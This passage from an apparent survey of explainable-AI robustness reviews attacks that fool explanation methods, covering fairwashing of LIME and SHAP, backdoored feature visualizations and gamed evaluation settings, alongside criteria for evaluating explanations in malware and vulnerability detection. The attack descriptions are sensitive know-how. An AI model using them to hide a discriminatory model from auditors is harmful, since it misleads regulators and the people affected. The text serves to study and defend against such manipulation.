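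The best generators made LIME much harder to fool on COMPAS and German Credit, but not on Communities and Crime. Many of that dataset's 100 features are shares of a population that must add up to one. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja suspect that the generators missed these strict dependencies while the attacker's model learned them. One generator, a neural network with poorly chosen settings, made LIME easier to fool. SHAP improved less than LIME, probably because it still mixes generated values with original ones. A third method, IME, was already fairly robust without a generator. It estimates Shapley values by direct sampling, without fitting a linear model.

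Realistic sampling also has drawbacks when nobody is attacking. It barely changed SHAP's explanations of ordinary models, but it changed LIME's considerably, so LIME results with and without it are not comparable. The inspector also needs suitable data. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja want the law to guarantee inspectors access to the training data of sensitive models. Sarpong and Commey add that the generator is itself a model that somebody has to validate.

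*Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* lists two other defences, a version of SHAP that draws its reference data from the neighbourhood of the input and a version of LIME that lets users rule out impossible variants of the input. Carmichael and Scheirer note that the LIME version needs an expert to write the constraints and works only with discrete data. They also find it unclear whether the SHAP version keeps SHAP's mathematical properties.

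SHAP has a more principled form of realistic sampling, called conditional Shapley values. The usual version computes the score for a set of known features $S$ by filling in the other features independently of them. The conditional version fills them in with values that occur together with the known ones:

$$v_{\text{usual}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[g(x_S, X_{\bar S})\right], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[g(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right],$$

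where $\bar S$ is the set of features outside $S$.

This changes what the relevances mean. Suppose a lender scores applicants only by gender, giving women −1 and men 1, and half of the applicants are women. The data also contain the form of address, "Ms" or "Mr", coded in the same way. For a woman, the usual version gives gender a relevance of −1 and the form of address 0. This correctly describes the model, but the method has to query it about women whose form of address is "Mr". The conditional version avoids such queries and gives each feature −½. Either feature alone reveals the score, so whichever is added first gets the full −1, and the method averages over both orders. With eight more features that always agree with gender, each of the ten gets −0.1.

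The conditional answer is defensible, because testing the model on realistic applicants cannot show which of the ten features it uses. But while realistic sampling blocks one method of fairwashing, it gives a lender another, which is to make gender look minor by adding features that duplicate it.

Conditional Shapley values are also hard to compute, because the exact formula requires the conditional distribution for every subset of features, and that distribution is usually unknown. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) approximates it with large models pretrained for tabular data. Better estimates may not help users much. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) compared several versions of SHAP in a study of professional analysts and found that the conditional version raised their confidence without making their judgements more accurate.

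Some recent attacks on SHAP work without recognising artificial inputs, so realistic sampling does not address them. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that a vendor can change how important race or another protected feature appears by encoding it differently before training, for example by merging categories. In *The Unseen Hand*, Khan and Khan (2026) reduced the relevance SHAP assigned to gender to almost zero on a diabetes dataset by post-processing a model's outputs.

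### Testing whether a model treats artificial inputs differently

A reviewer can also leave the variants unrealistic and check whether the model behaves strangely on them. Carmichael and Scheirer compare the model's label for each input with its labels for the most similar real cases. A model that uses race to classify real people and a random number to classify artificial inputs will often give an artificial input a different label from its real neighbours. Their score measures how much more unusual the labels are on artificial inputs than on real ones.

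They tested it on the same three datasets. The models without the attack used the discriminatory rule with nothing to conceal it. Ranges in the table cover attacks with one and two decoys.

| Dataset | LIME, no attack | LIME, attack | SHAP, no attack | SHAP, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.13 |

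A single threshold separates all the attacks from all the unmanipulated models. It can lie anywhere between 0.00 and 0.12 for SHAP, but only between 0.11 and 0.12 for LIME. LIME is the easiest method to fool and also the hardest to test, because its variants are so unrealistic that even an unmanipulated model labels them oddly. With only three unmanipulated models and five attacks for each method, a reviewer could not confidently set LIME's threshold in advance for a new dataset.

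The same comparison can repair an explanation. When Carmichael and Scheirer discarded the suspicious variants and drew new ones, race reappeared among the top features for COMPAS.

The test needs only the model's final decisions, not its parameters or probabilities. The score became consistent with about 1,000 artificial variants per case, so querying the model takes most of the resources. The reviewer must also collect realistic reference data independently of the model's owner, though on COMPAS a tenth of the available data worked nearly as well as all of it. The results don't establish how well the test would work against an adaptive attack, since Slack's team had not designed its models to evade it. An attacker could try a harmless rule that agrees with the discriminatory one more often, but this would hide less of the discrimination.

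### Pictures of what a unit detects

Feature visualization has a similar weakness, although it explains a part of the network instead of a single prediction. The method starts from an image of random noise and repeatedly changes it to raise one unit's activation. If the result looks like feathers, the user concludes that the unit detects feathers. The method computes gradients only at synthetic images, which differ from real photographs throughout the search.

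Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that a network can process photographs separately from the synthetic images used to visualize its features. The units they added to the image classifier Inception-V1 respond normally to photographs but make the visualizations show something else, such as the Mona Lisa. Falsifying every visualization in the last layer reduced ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method made all 512 visualizations in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly identical with no loss of accuracy. Both methods add components that an inspector familiar with the standard design could notice.

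*Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues, 2024; presented at NeurIPS in 2025) removed this giveaway by changing only the network's parameters. The training reshapes a unit's activation where the search starts and along the path to a chosen target image, so that every step leads towards the target. It also keeps the network's activations on real images close to the original ones. The paper proves that the simplest form of the search then reaches the target, and uses experiments to support the claim for the more elaborate forms used in practice. The team brings together the two German lines of research, with Müller from the Berlin group and Warnecke and Rieck, who had worked on the Braunschweig criteria.

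| Network | Unit | Target image | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-layer network, MNIST | Zero | A cross | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| VGG-9, CIFAR-10 | Cat | The word "fake" | 86.3% | 85.2% |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | Gondola | Combine harvester | 71.9% | 71.4% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Wolf spider | Dalmatian with a tennis ball | 76.1% | 75.1% |
| ViT-L/32, ImageNet | Broccoli | Sea lions on rocks | 77.0% | 76.1% |

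The forgeries were nearly perfect for the first two networks but only approximate on ImageNet. The ResNet-50 picture had the Dalmatian's eyes and fur and the green of the ball, but not the composition of the target photograph. This may still mislead a user, who wants to know what the unit detects and would not compare the picture with a target.

The manipulation reduced accuracy much more in small networks. Among 16 versions of VGG trained on CIFAR-10, the narrowest lost between 30 and 51 percentage points and the widest between 2 and 5. Spare capacity evidently helps the attacker, which is a concern for anyone inspecting large models. However, the largest network tested was an image model from 2021.

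The team turned that model, CLIP ViT-L/14, into a weapon detector and deliberately made it classify every assault rifle as harmless. Before the manipulation, a visualization of the detector's internal feature for assault rifles clearly showed a rifle, which could have led an auditor to the fault. After the manipulation, it showed a penguin. The detector still classified every assault rifle as harmless and still recognised 98.0% of other weapons, compared with 99.3% before. The manipulation took about five minutes on one graphics card.

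As a simple check, Bareeva and colleagues propose looking at the real images that activate the unit most. Because the manipulation preserves behaviour on real images, these should still show what the unit detects. Of the 100 most activating images, about 91 stayed the same for the rifle feature and about 72 for the wolf spider unit. No penguin appeared among the 100 for the rifle feature, so an auditor would notice that the visualization did not match. For the spider unit, however, the most activating image was now a Dalmatian, so an auditor should look at more than the first few. The check also requires a test set that contains the relevant objects, since an auditor without pictures of assault rifles could not discover what the rifle feature detects.

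An attacker might manipulate the real examples as well. Geirhos and colleagues cite work by Nanfack and others showing that retraining can change which real images activate a unit most, and warn that visualizations and real examples may be unreliable even in combination. They also question visualizations of unmanipulated networks. In the first two thirds of an ordinary Inception-V1, activations from a class's visualization resembled activations from real images of that class no more than activations from images of other classes did. They also prove that knowing which images activate a unit most and least guarantees nothing about its response to other images. If the activation ranges from 0 to 1, a user can always guess 0.5 and be wrong by at most 0.5, and for a general neural network no method of using the visualization can guarantee a smaller error. They therefore recommend using feature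 visualization to form hypotheses about a network, which the user must then confirm by other means.

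## Criteria for judging explanation methods in security tasks

Warnecke and colleagues proposed six criteria for choosing an explanation method in security tasks. They consider descriptive accuracy and sparsity important in any field, and completeness, stability, efficiency and robustness especially important in security, where an adversary may submit inputs designed to corrupt or slow down the explanation. They then compared three white-box methods (Gradient, Integrated Gradients and LRP) with three black-box methods (LIME, SHAP and LEMNA).

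LEMNA is the only one of the six designed for security. LIME treats the network as roughly linear near the input and its features as independent, which suits program code poorly because neighbouring instructions work together. Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018), in *LEMNA*, replaced LIME's single linear model with a weighted mixture of $K$ linear models,

$$u(z) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \pi_j\left(\beta_j \cdot z + \epsilon_j\right),$$

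where $\beta_j$ holds the coefficients of model $j$, $\pi_j$ is its weight and $\epsilon_j$ is random noise. Several linear pieces can follow a bent decision boundary more closely than one. A further constraint, the fused lasso, limits how much the coefficients of neighbouring features may differ. Guo's team reported much higher fidelity than existing methods achieved.

Warnecke's team rebuilt four published security systems to test the methods:

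| System | Task | Input | Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | Android malware | Thousands of binary features, such as permissions and web addresses | Fully connected | 98.0% |
| Mimicus+ | Malicious PDFs | 135 features of the document, converted to binary values | Fully connected | 99.4% |
| DAMD | Android malware | Raw bytecode, up to 520,000 instructions | Convolutional | 94.9% |
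| VulDeePecker | Vulnerabilities in C and C++ code | Snippets of 50 tokens | Recurrent | 90.8% |

Criteria matter only if the methods disagree. To check this, the team compared the sets $T_i$ and $T_j$ of the $k$ most relevant features from two methods:

$$\mathrm{IS}(i, j) = \frac{|T_i \cap T_j|}{k}.$$

Suppose one method's top five features for a PDF are its numbers of JavaScript elements, fonts, pages, objects and images, and another's are the numbers of JavaScript elements and objects, the author's name, the creation date and the file's version. The lists share two of five features, so their overlap is 0.4. On real inputs the top features differed considerably, and for VulDeePecker every method produced a different top ten.

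### Descriptive accuracy and sparsity

Descriptive accuracy measures how fast the network's score falls when someone removes the features that a map ranks highest. With $x_{(i)}$ for the feature with the $i$-th highest relevance,

$$\mathrm{DA}_k(x) = g\left(x \mid x_{(1)} = 0, \dots, x_{(k)} = 0\right).$$

Warnecke and colleagues averaged this score over many inputs, plotted it against $k$ and took the area under the curve. A small area means the score fell quickly and the map had highlighted features the network relied on. To remove features, they set them to zero for Drebin+ and Mimicus+, replaced instructions with one that does nothing for DAMD, and replaced tokens with a vector of zeros for VulDeePecker.

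Their example is a snippet of code that copies 100 characters into a buffer with room for 50. Integrated Gradients highlights `wmemset`, the call that fills the source text. LIME highlights `memmove`, the call that does the copying, and counts `wmemset` as evidence against a vulnerability. The overflow happens in `memmove`, so a programmer would probably prefer LIME's explanation, but the network may have learned to rely on other features. Descriptive accuracy is meant to measure which explanation describes the network better.

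An analyst also cannot read thousands of highlighted features. Sparsity therefore measures how many relevances are close to zero. After scaling the relevances to lie between −1 and 1, the team computed their distribution $h$ and the "mass around zero",

$$\mathrm{MAZ}(r) = \int_{-r}^{r} h(t)\, dt,$$

which is the share of features whose scaled relevance is at most $r$ in size. The area under this curve equals one minus the average absolute relevance, so higher values mean sparser maps. For the toy malware detector from the beginning, Gradient × Input gave $(5, -2, 0)$. Dividing by 5 gives $(1, -0.4, 0)$, and the area is $1 - 1.4/3 = 0.53$. On one malicious app, LRP gave 14 features a scaled relevance above 0.2, while LEMNA gave 2,048.

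A single extreme value can make a map look sparse, because scaling shrinks all the other values. A map that highlights one meaningless feature is also sparse. Warnecke and colleagues therefore require a good method to meet both criteria.

The table gives the areas for descriptive accuracy, where lower is better, and the average area for sparsity, where higher is better.

| Method | Drebin+ | Mimicus+ | DAMD | VulDeePecker | Sparsity |
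|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.472 | 0.213 | 0.858 | 0.856 | 0.867 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.446 | 0.206 | 0.499 | 0.574 | 0.886 |
| LRP | 0.474 | 0.213 | 0.504 | 0.625 | 0.873 |
| LIME | 0.580 | 0.257 | 0.919 | 0.571 | 0.772 |
| LEMNA | 0.656 | 0.405 | 0.983 | 0.764 | 0.612 |
| SHAP | 0.891 | 0.565 | 0.966 | 0.869 | 0.757 |

Integrated Gradients and LRP have the best average descriptive accuracy, where lower scores are better. Their lead is clearest on DAMD, where removing the features that any other method ranked highest hardly affected the classifier. LIME matches Integrated Gradients on VulDeePecker, so the averages do not show which of the two explains the buffer overflow better. Warnecke and colleagues conclude that white-box methods beat black-box ones on every criterion, but LIME, a black-box method, has a slightly better average (0.582) than Gradient, a white-box method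 (0.600).

Contrary to the claim by Guo and colleagues, LEMNA did worse than LIME on all four systems. Both teams measured fidelity on a PDF malware classifier, but their other systems differed, and Warnecke's team wrote its own version of LEMNA. The result at least shows that designing an explanation method for security doesn't guarantee that it will perform better on security tasks.

### Completeness, stability and efficiency

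A method is complete if it gives a usable explanation for every possible input. White-box methods that compute relevance directly from the network's weights meet this requirement by construction. Black-box methods can fail if nearly all the altered copies of an input get the same label, because the regression then has too little variation in the labels to fit. In one example, Drebin+ classifies an Android app as harmless. The Gradient method marks the touchscreen feature, the launcher category and the internet permission as relevant, while SHAP returns only zeros.

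This happens because a few features make an app look malicious, whereas many make it look harmless, so deleting features often makes malware look harmless but rarely does the reverse. Warnecke and colleagues found that black-box methods could sometimes produce a usable explanation if at least 5% of the altered copies switched class. In their detailed results, only 24% of the harmless apps in Drebin+ reached this threshold, although the text of the paper says 31%. The share for DAMD was 6%. On every system, at least 94% of the malicious inputs reached the threshold.

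Analysts can usually get an explanation when a detector raises an alarm. They are more likely to get an empty one when they ask why the detector classified a file as harmless, as they would when investigating malware it missed.

An explanation method is stable if repeated runs on the same input give the same explanation. The team measured stability with the overlap score. In one example, some of LEMNA's most relevant features for a PDF had almost no relevance in the next run. The table gives run times on an ordinary server processor and the average overlap between runs, using the top 50 features for DAMD and the top ten for the other systems.

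| Method | Overlap: Drebin+ | Overlap: Mimicus+ | Overlap: DAMD | Overlap: VulDeePecker | Seconds: Drebin+ | Seconds: DAMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.008 | 0.011 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| LRP | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.008 | 0.013 |
| LIME | 0.480 | 0.446 | 0.040 | 0.446 | 0.031 | 0.74 |
| LEMNA | 0.421 | 0.304 | 0.016 | 0.416 | 4.6 | 690 |
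| SHAP | 0.257 | 0.411 | 0.007 | 0.440 | 9.1 | 4.5 |

For every black-box method, repeated runs shared less than half of their top features. On DAMD, two runs of LIME shared on average two features out of 50, and two runs of SHAP usually shared none. White-box methods involve no randomness, so they get a perfect stability score, at least 2.1 times that of any black-box method.

The black-box scores depend partly on how many altered copies of each input the methods use. LIME and LEMNA used 500, which is too few to determine the relevance of hundreds of thousands of instructions. More copies would probably raise the overlap but take longer. A perfect score is also no sign of quality, since fixing the seed of LIME's random number generator gives one by making the map repeatable, without making it more accurate.

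An explanation method is efficient if it does not delay an expert's usual work. Warnecke and colleagues set no limit in seconds, because acceptable delays depend on the task, but they give LEMNA as an example of an inefficient method. On DAMD, it took more than 11 minutes on average and about an hour for the largest app. On the other three systems, it took a few seconds.

LIME was faster than Integrated Gradients on Drebin+ and VulDeePecker, which again contradicts the claim that white-box methods perform better on every criterion. However, the times for LIME, LEMNA and SHAP exclude the time spent creating the altered copies and querying the network.

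### Flaws in the training data

The team also read the explanations as an analyst would, and found that several detectors relied on features unrelated to security. In Mimicus+, these included the number of trailer sections in a PDF and the number of boxes in US letter format. The two strongest signs of malware were counts of JavaScript elements. JavaScript appears in 88% of the malicious documents and 6% of the harmless ones, so it is a sensible clue, but an attacker might evade the detector by hiding the scripts or not using them.

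Drebin+ treated the combination of a touchscreen, the launcher category and internet access as a sign of a harmless app, although malware often has all three. Its evidence for malware made more sense, such as permission to send text messages, which the FakeInstaller family uses to run up charges with premium services.

VulDeePecker gave high relevance to semicolons, brackets and equality signs, which suggests it had memorised quirks of its training data. It also cuts each snippet to 50 tokens and replaces numbers with placeholders. An analyst might see a highlighted placeholder and think the network had compared buffer sizes of 50 and 100, but the network never received those numbers.

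The paper's conclusion reports such flaws in all four systems, but its discussion of DAMD mentions none. For DAMD, LRP and Integrated Gradients highlighted instructions that matched what the malware does. In the GoldDream family, these instructions belonged to a function that intercepts text messages and calls and stores them before sending them to a server.

These findings are a good argument for using explanations during development. The developer has no reason to falsify the maps and can check a suspicion against the data, as the team did by counting JavaScript in both classes.

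### Explaining a copy of the model

White-box methods need the network's parameters, which a customer or auditor may not have. Warnecke and colleagues then recommend either LIME or a surrogate model. To build a surrogate, the user sends many inputs to the original model and trains a new network on the outputs, a technique also known as model stealing. The user can then apply LRP to the surrogate.

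The team trained copies of Drebin+ and Mimicus+ with one, two and three hidden layers. LRP's top ten features for the copies overlapped with those for the original by about 0.7 on Drebin+ and 0.55 on Mimicus+. Both overlaps were higher than the 0.45 to 0.48 between two runs of LIME on the same systems. The Drebin+ copies agreed more with one another (about 0.85) than with the original, so agreement among several copies does not prove that their explanations are right.

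A surrogate is also a weak check on a dishonest owner. It is trained only on the original model's outputs, and the Berlin work on model manipulation showed that networks with the same outputs on real data can have very different gradients. If the owner has falsified the original's explanation maps, the surrogate's maps may be unaffected because it doesn't copy the original's parameters. For the same reason, a surrogate's maps also differ from those of an unmanipulated original, so a difference doesn't prove that the original's maps are false.

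### Robustness and discrete features

Warnecke and colleagues call an explanation method robust if an adversarial perturbation cannot decouple its relevances from the prediction. Unlike the formal definitions discussed earlier, this one does not limit the size of the perturbation or the change in the map. The team ran no attacks and based its ratings on three published ones: the Berlin attack, the attack by Slack's team on LIME and SHAP, and one by Zhang and colleagues that changes the label but keeps the map. Warnecke's team argued that LEMNA would be vulnerable in the same way as LIME and SHAP because it also queries the network on altered inputs.

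All six methods received the lowest rating for robustness, so this criterion did not affect the ranking. The team concluded that Integrated Gradients and LRP meet the criteria best, yet the Berlin attack manipulates the explanations from both. The recommendation is sound for a developer who controls the inputs and the network, but it offers no protection if an attacker can tailor a malicious file to the explanation method.

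The ratings could have been based on measurements. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, describes the usual procedure in a catalogue of evaluation methods. The tester attacks each explanation by changing the input within a set bound, then reports either how much the explanation map changed or how often the attack passed a fixed success threshold.

Such a test would have been harder to run on these systems than on photographs. An attacker can change a pixel by 1%, but a binary feature, such as whether an app requests a permission, can only switch between 0 and 1. Careless changes to bytecode or source code can also break the program. Warnecke and colleagues believe that attackers could adapt the existing methods, but that this requires further research.

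Discrete features make the gradient-based search harder but allow larger changes. As a rough comparison, an attacker would have to switch 144 of an app's binary features to move them by a distance of 12, about the most that the 2019 attack moved ImageNet photographs. Such a change can still go unnoticed because nobody looks at an app's feature list as they would at a photograph. It mainly has to leave the malware working, and adding unused web addresses or permissions often does.

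They also do little against someone who controls the model, as the backdoored Android malware detector described earlier shows.

Ganz, Härterich and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Discovery*, measured a weaker property on source code. They represented each program as a graph of statements and dependencies, deleted some of its connections at random, and checked how many of the most relevant nodes stayed the same. An attacker who chooses which connections to delete needs no more deletions to cause the same change, so a method that passes this test may still be easy to attack.

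### Problems with removing features

Descriptive accuracy shares a weakness with LIME and SHAP because it measures the network's behaviour on inputs with pieces missing. For example, Mimicus+ has two features that count JavaScript, and setting only one to zero describes a document that hardly exists in practice. If the score then falls, the cause may be the loss of evidence or the strangeness of the input. If it doesn't fall, the network may have used the other feature. A model like those built by Slack's team, which follow a different rule on artificial inputs, could also distort this test.

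The replacement value also favours some kinds of explanation. For the toy app, Gradient ranks the text-message permission first. The app doesn't request that permission, so setting the feature to zero leaves the score at 2. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros ranks the ten network calls first, and removing them lowers the score to −3. Both maps are correct, but the test would rate Integrated Gradients as more accurate because its baseline matches the test's replacement value of zero.

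*An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023) found that results for image classifiers varied with the value used to replace removed pixels, and recommended testing several values. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (November 2026) shows more generally that different measures of faithfulness can rank the same explanations differently, so researchers need to justify their choice of measure.

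### Choosing the test that favours a method

Someone who wants to promote an explanation method can exploit this freedom. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, searched for settings of a removal test that would make a chosen method win. For a chosen method $m$ with map $e_m$, they looked for the settings $a$ that solve

$$\max_{a \in A}\; F(e_m, a) - \sum_{m' \ne m} F(e_{m'}, a),$$

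where $F$ is the method's evaluation score, oriented so that higher is better, and $A$ contains only settings common in published work. They varied the number of pixels removed per step, the replacement (two kinds of random noise or blurring) and whether to normalise the maps. This gives 18 combinations, few enough to try all of them.

On MNIST, replacing pixels with uniform noise made LRP the worst of three methods, with an area of 25.2 compared with 20.2 for Gradient and 23.9 for KernelSHAP (lower is better). Blurring the pixels instead made LRP the best, at 19.3 compared with 23.0 and 24.9. On a set of small chest X-rays, Wickstrøm and colleagues could make any of the three methods rank first. Areas in the table can be compared only within a row because the rows use different settings.

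| Settings | LRP | Gradient | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 21.3 | 23.3 | 22.1 |
| Chosen to favour LRP | 43.5 | 47.4 | 45.3 |
| Chosen to favour Gradient | 25.9 | 19.6 | 20.0 |
| Chosen to favour KernelSHAP | 26.4 | 20.0 | 19.6 |

The search did not always succeed. Gradient stayed ahead on ImageNet whichever method the team favoured, although some settings nearly eliminated its lead. Rankings are most at risk of being reversed when the methods are already close, as Gradient, LRP and Integrated Gradients were on Drebin+ and Mimicus+. The large gaps on DAMD would probably be harder to reverse, but nobody seems to have tried.

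As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues rank the methods under every setting and average the ranks. On a scale where 0 is best, LRP scored 0.29 across the four datasets, KernelSHAP 0.31 and Gradient 0.41. The first two are practically tied, given that KernelSHAP's standard deviation is 0.31. Averaging makes it harder to pick a convenient setting, but it takes much more computation. The choice of which settings to include can still influence the result, so it matters whether the researchers fixed them before seeing the scores.

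### Explaining the detector or finding the flaw

An explanation map can correctly show what a detector relies on and still lead an analyst to the wrong line of code. In *Hunting for Truth*, Ganz, Rall and colleagues (2023) criticise descriptive accuracy for missing such cases. They give the analogy of a classifier that tells boats from cars by detecting water. A map that highlights the water scores well because removing the water ruins the prediction, even though water is not what makes something a boat. Descriptive accuracy uses the same model to produce the explanation and to judge it.

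Their alternative uses a fuzzer, a program that feeds generated inputs to another program until that program crashes. They took the ten most relevant lines from each map, directed the fuzzer towards them, and recorded which ran before each crash and how close to the crash they were. The tests used two detectors based on graph neural networks and vulnerable versions of three open-source libraries.

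| Method | Highlighted lines executed before a crash | Mean distance to the crash |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 15.5% | 0.084 s |
| SmoothGrad | 11.1% | 0.077 s |
| PGExplainer | 10.0% | 0.088 s |
| Grad-CAM | 9.3% | 0.097 s |
| Random lines in the vulnerable function | 8.2% | 0.124 s |

GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, which are designed for graph networks, learn which connections in the graph a prediction depends on. On one of the detectors, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad had better descriptive accuracy than both of them, yet GNNExplainer found the most lines involved in crashes. Ganz's team concludes that descriptive accuracy is misleading. Grad-CAM's results support this conclusion better than SmoothGrad's, because the lines SmoothGrad picked were closest to the crash. The explanations had some practical value, since the fuzzer reproduced one known flaw in under three minutes with SmoothGrad's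 help and in 13 minutes without it.

The fuzzer does not measure faithfulness, however. If a detector relies on semicolons, a map that highlights semicolons is faithful, but the fuzzer will score it poorly. That score helps an analyst who wants to find the flaw, but a reviewer who wants to know how the detector works would learn more from the map. The method also covers only crash-causing flaws that a fuzzer can reach.

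*Beyond Fidelity* (2024) separately measures how well explanations describe the detector and how well they locate vulnerable lines. *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* (2025) compares the lines that most influence a prediction with the lines that are actually vulnerable. Across several detectors and datasets, lines without flaws consistently biased the predictions. Artefacts like those Warnecke's team saw in VulDeePecker therefore seem to be a common problem in such detectors.

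### Whether the recommendation carries over

The 2021 study by Ganz and colleagues, including Warnecke and Rieck, tested twelve explanation methods on three graph networks for finding vulnerabilities. This time the team measured the fall in accuracy after removing the most relevant nodes, so higher values are better. They also included a map of random numbers as a baseline, which the comparison of the original six methods lacks.

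| Method | Devign | ReVeal | Vulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| LRP | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| CAM, a forerunner of Grad-CAM | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Random map | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

No method was best on all three. On ReVeal, Integrated Gradients and LRP did worse than the random map. Integrated Gradients mostly kept its most relevant nodes when connections were removed at random, with an overlap of about 0.7, but its sparsity was only 0.14 to 0.19, compared with an average of 0.89 on the four earlier systems. The Devign results deserve little weight because the rebuilt detector was right only 56% of the time. Even so, a developer cannot assume that the recommendation of Integrated Gradients and LRP applies to a new kind of network.

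Integrated Gradients also did well on other security tasks. *SoK: Modeling Explainability in Security Analytics* (Bhusal, Shin and colleagues, 2023) compared explanation methods on unusual events in system logs, malicious PDFs and manipulated images. Its eight measures included a different test of faithfulness, which correlates relevance with the fall in the network's confidence. On this test, Integrated Gradients scored highest at 0.78, LIME and SHAP reached 0.22 and 0.17, and Gradient came last at 0.11. Gradient had nearly tied with Integrated Gradients on the PDF task under descriptive accuracy, so its rank seems to depend strongly on the measure and the task.

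Good scores also did not guarantee good explanations. Occlusion, which hides one feature at a time and records the change in the output, scored 0.68 for faithfulness. But its top features for malicious PDFs included the time zone of the creation date, and it was the only method that missed all the features the team named as key signs of malware, such as the JavaScript counts.

### Asking analysts

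Bhusal, Shin and colleagues also interviewed security experts. For the log data, half the methods ranked an event highest by relevance that an expert with over ten years of experience thought should not be near the top. A malware expert would use only the methods that ranked the position of images in the PDF first, such as Integrated Gradients. The experts understood the maps after a short introduction, but none thought current methods explain enough for real tasks.

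The interviews cover only a handful of people, but they are useful evidence about usability. They are weak evidence about faithfulness, because an expert who prefers methods that highlight familiar features may reject a map that correctly exposes a flaw in the detector, and an attacker who can choose the map would choose one that looks familiar.

User studies are rare. Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 300 papers for *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications* and analysed 75 in detail. Most of the methods were meant to help users of a model make decisions, but only 14% of the cases included a user study. *Explainable Attention-Guided Stacked Graph Neural Networks for Malware Detection* (2025) also tests its explanations with numerical measures and leaves studies with experts to future work.

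*TraceRAG* (2025) is an exception. In its evaluation, specialists from Google's Android security team judged reports that a language model had written about malicious apps. In 56% of 25 responses, the specialists said the system had identified the malicious functions correctly. They reported missing functions in 16% and were unsure in 28%. When asked about the flagged code, 34% found all of it useful, and another 34% found most of it useful but some of it misleading.

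Recent work has moved from relevance maps to written explanations, which analysts find easier to check against the code. *Malaika* (2026) evaluates AI agents on 255 Android apps. Analysts wrote reports on these apps and verified the malicious behaviour by hand, but a language model grades the overall quality of the agents' reports. In *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026), two reviewers checked 420 explanations of code. They rated 98% and almost 100% of GPT-5.4's explanations as fully correct, compared with 58% and 66% of those by a smaller open model.

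These scores show high factual accuracy, which may be all an analyst looking for a flaw needs. But the reviewers checked the text against the code, not against how a detector works. A language model could accurately describe a buffer overflow even if the detector had raised the alarm because of semicolons.

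## Whether explanations can serve as evidence in an audit

An analyst who gets a misleading map from a malware detector can still examine the file. An auditor often has little to go on besides what the audited company provides. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a lender's model discriminates against women, and receives explanation maps in which gender has almost no relevance. The maps are evidence of fairness only if a discriminatory lender would have had trouble producing them. This requires three conditions:

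1. The maps come from the model that makes the lending decisions.
2. The lender cannot steer the explanation method, for example by choosing its settings or by repeating a random method like LIME until the result looks good.
3. The lender did not choose the data, which include the cases explained and any reference data that the method compares them with.

Maps that meet all three conditions may still not answer the regulator's question. In experiments by Bilodeau's team, SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than random guessing at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output. The conditions matter mainly for maps that clear the lender. If the lender's own maps show high relevance for gender, the regulator can take them seriously, because the lender had no reason to invent them.

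### A fairer substitute for the real model

*Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) describes a company whose customers complain about unfair decisions and demand an explanation. The company keeps its discriminatory model but shows the customers a simpler one that makes mostly the same decisions and discriminates less. This is system manipulation, because the decisions and the explanation come from different models.

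The substitute is a rule list, a short series of if-then rules that a reader tries in order until one applies. To find a suitable list, the company minimises

$$(1-\beta)\cdot\text{disagreement} + \beta\cdot\text{unfairness} + \lambda K.$$

Disagreement is the share of customers for whom the two models decide differently. Unfairness is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions, and $K$ is the number of rules. The weights $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set the importance of fairness and brevity. After finding the best list, the algorithm bans one of that list's conditions and searches again. It produced 50 candidates for each setting, and the company could pick the most convenient one.

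The team tested this on census records, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and on records of Florida defendants, to predict whether they would reoffend. The original models were random forests, which combine many decision trees. Among the candidates that at least halved the unfairness, the team chose the one that agreed most often with the original model.

| Dataset | Groups compared | Unfairness of the original | Unfairness of the substitute | Agreement |
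|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | Men and women | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| ProPublica Recidivism | White and Black defendants | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

An auditing tool that ranks features by their influence placed gender second for the original income model and last for its substitute. The recidivism substitute is less convincing because it gets one decision in four wrong, and an auditor who compares the two models would notice this.

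High agreement between a substitute model and the real one offers little protection against a misleading explanation. Suppose a lender's model accepts 300 of 1,000 men and 170 of 1,000 women, a gap of 0.13. A substitute that makes the same decisions, except that it accepts 130 more women, has no gap, yet it agrees with the real model on 93.5% of applicants. Any simple model of a complicated one makes errors, so the lender can blame the 6.5% disagreement on the simplification needed to make the explanation readable.

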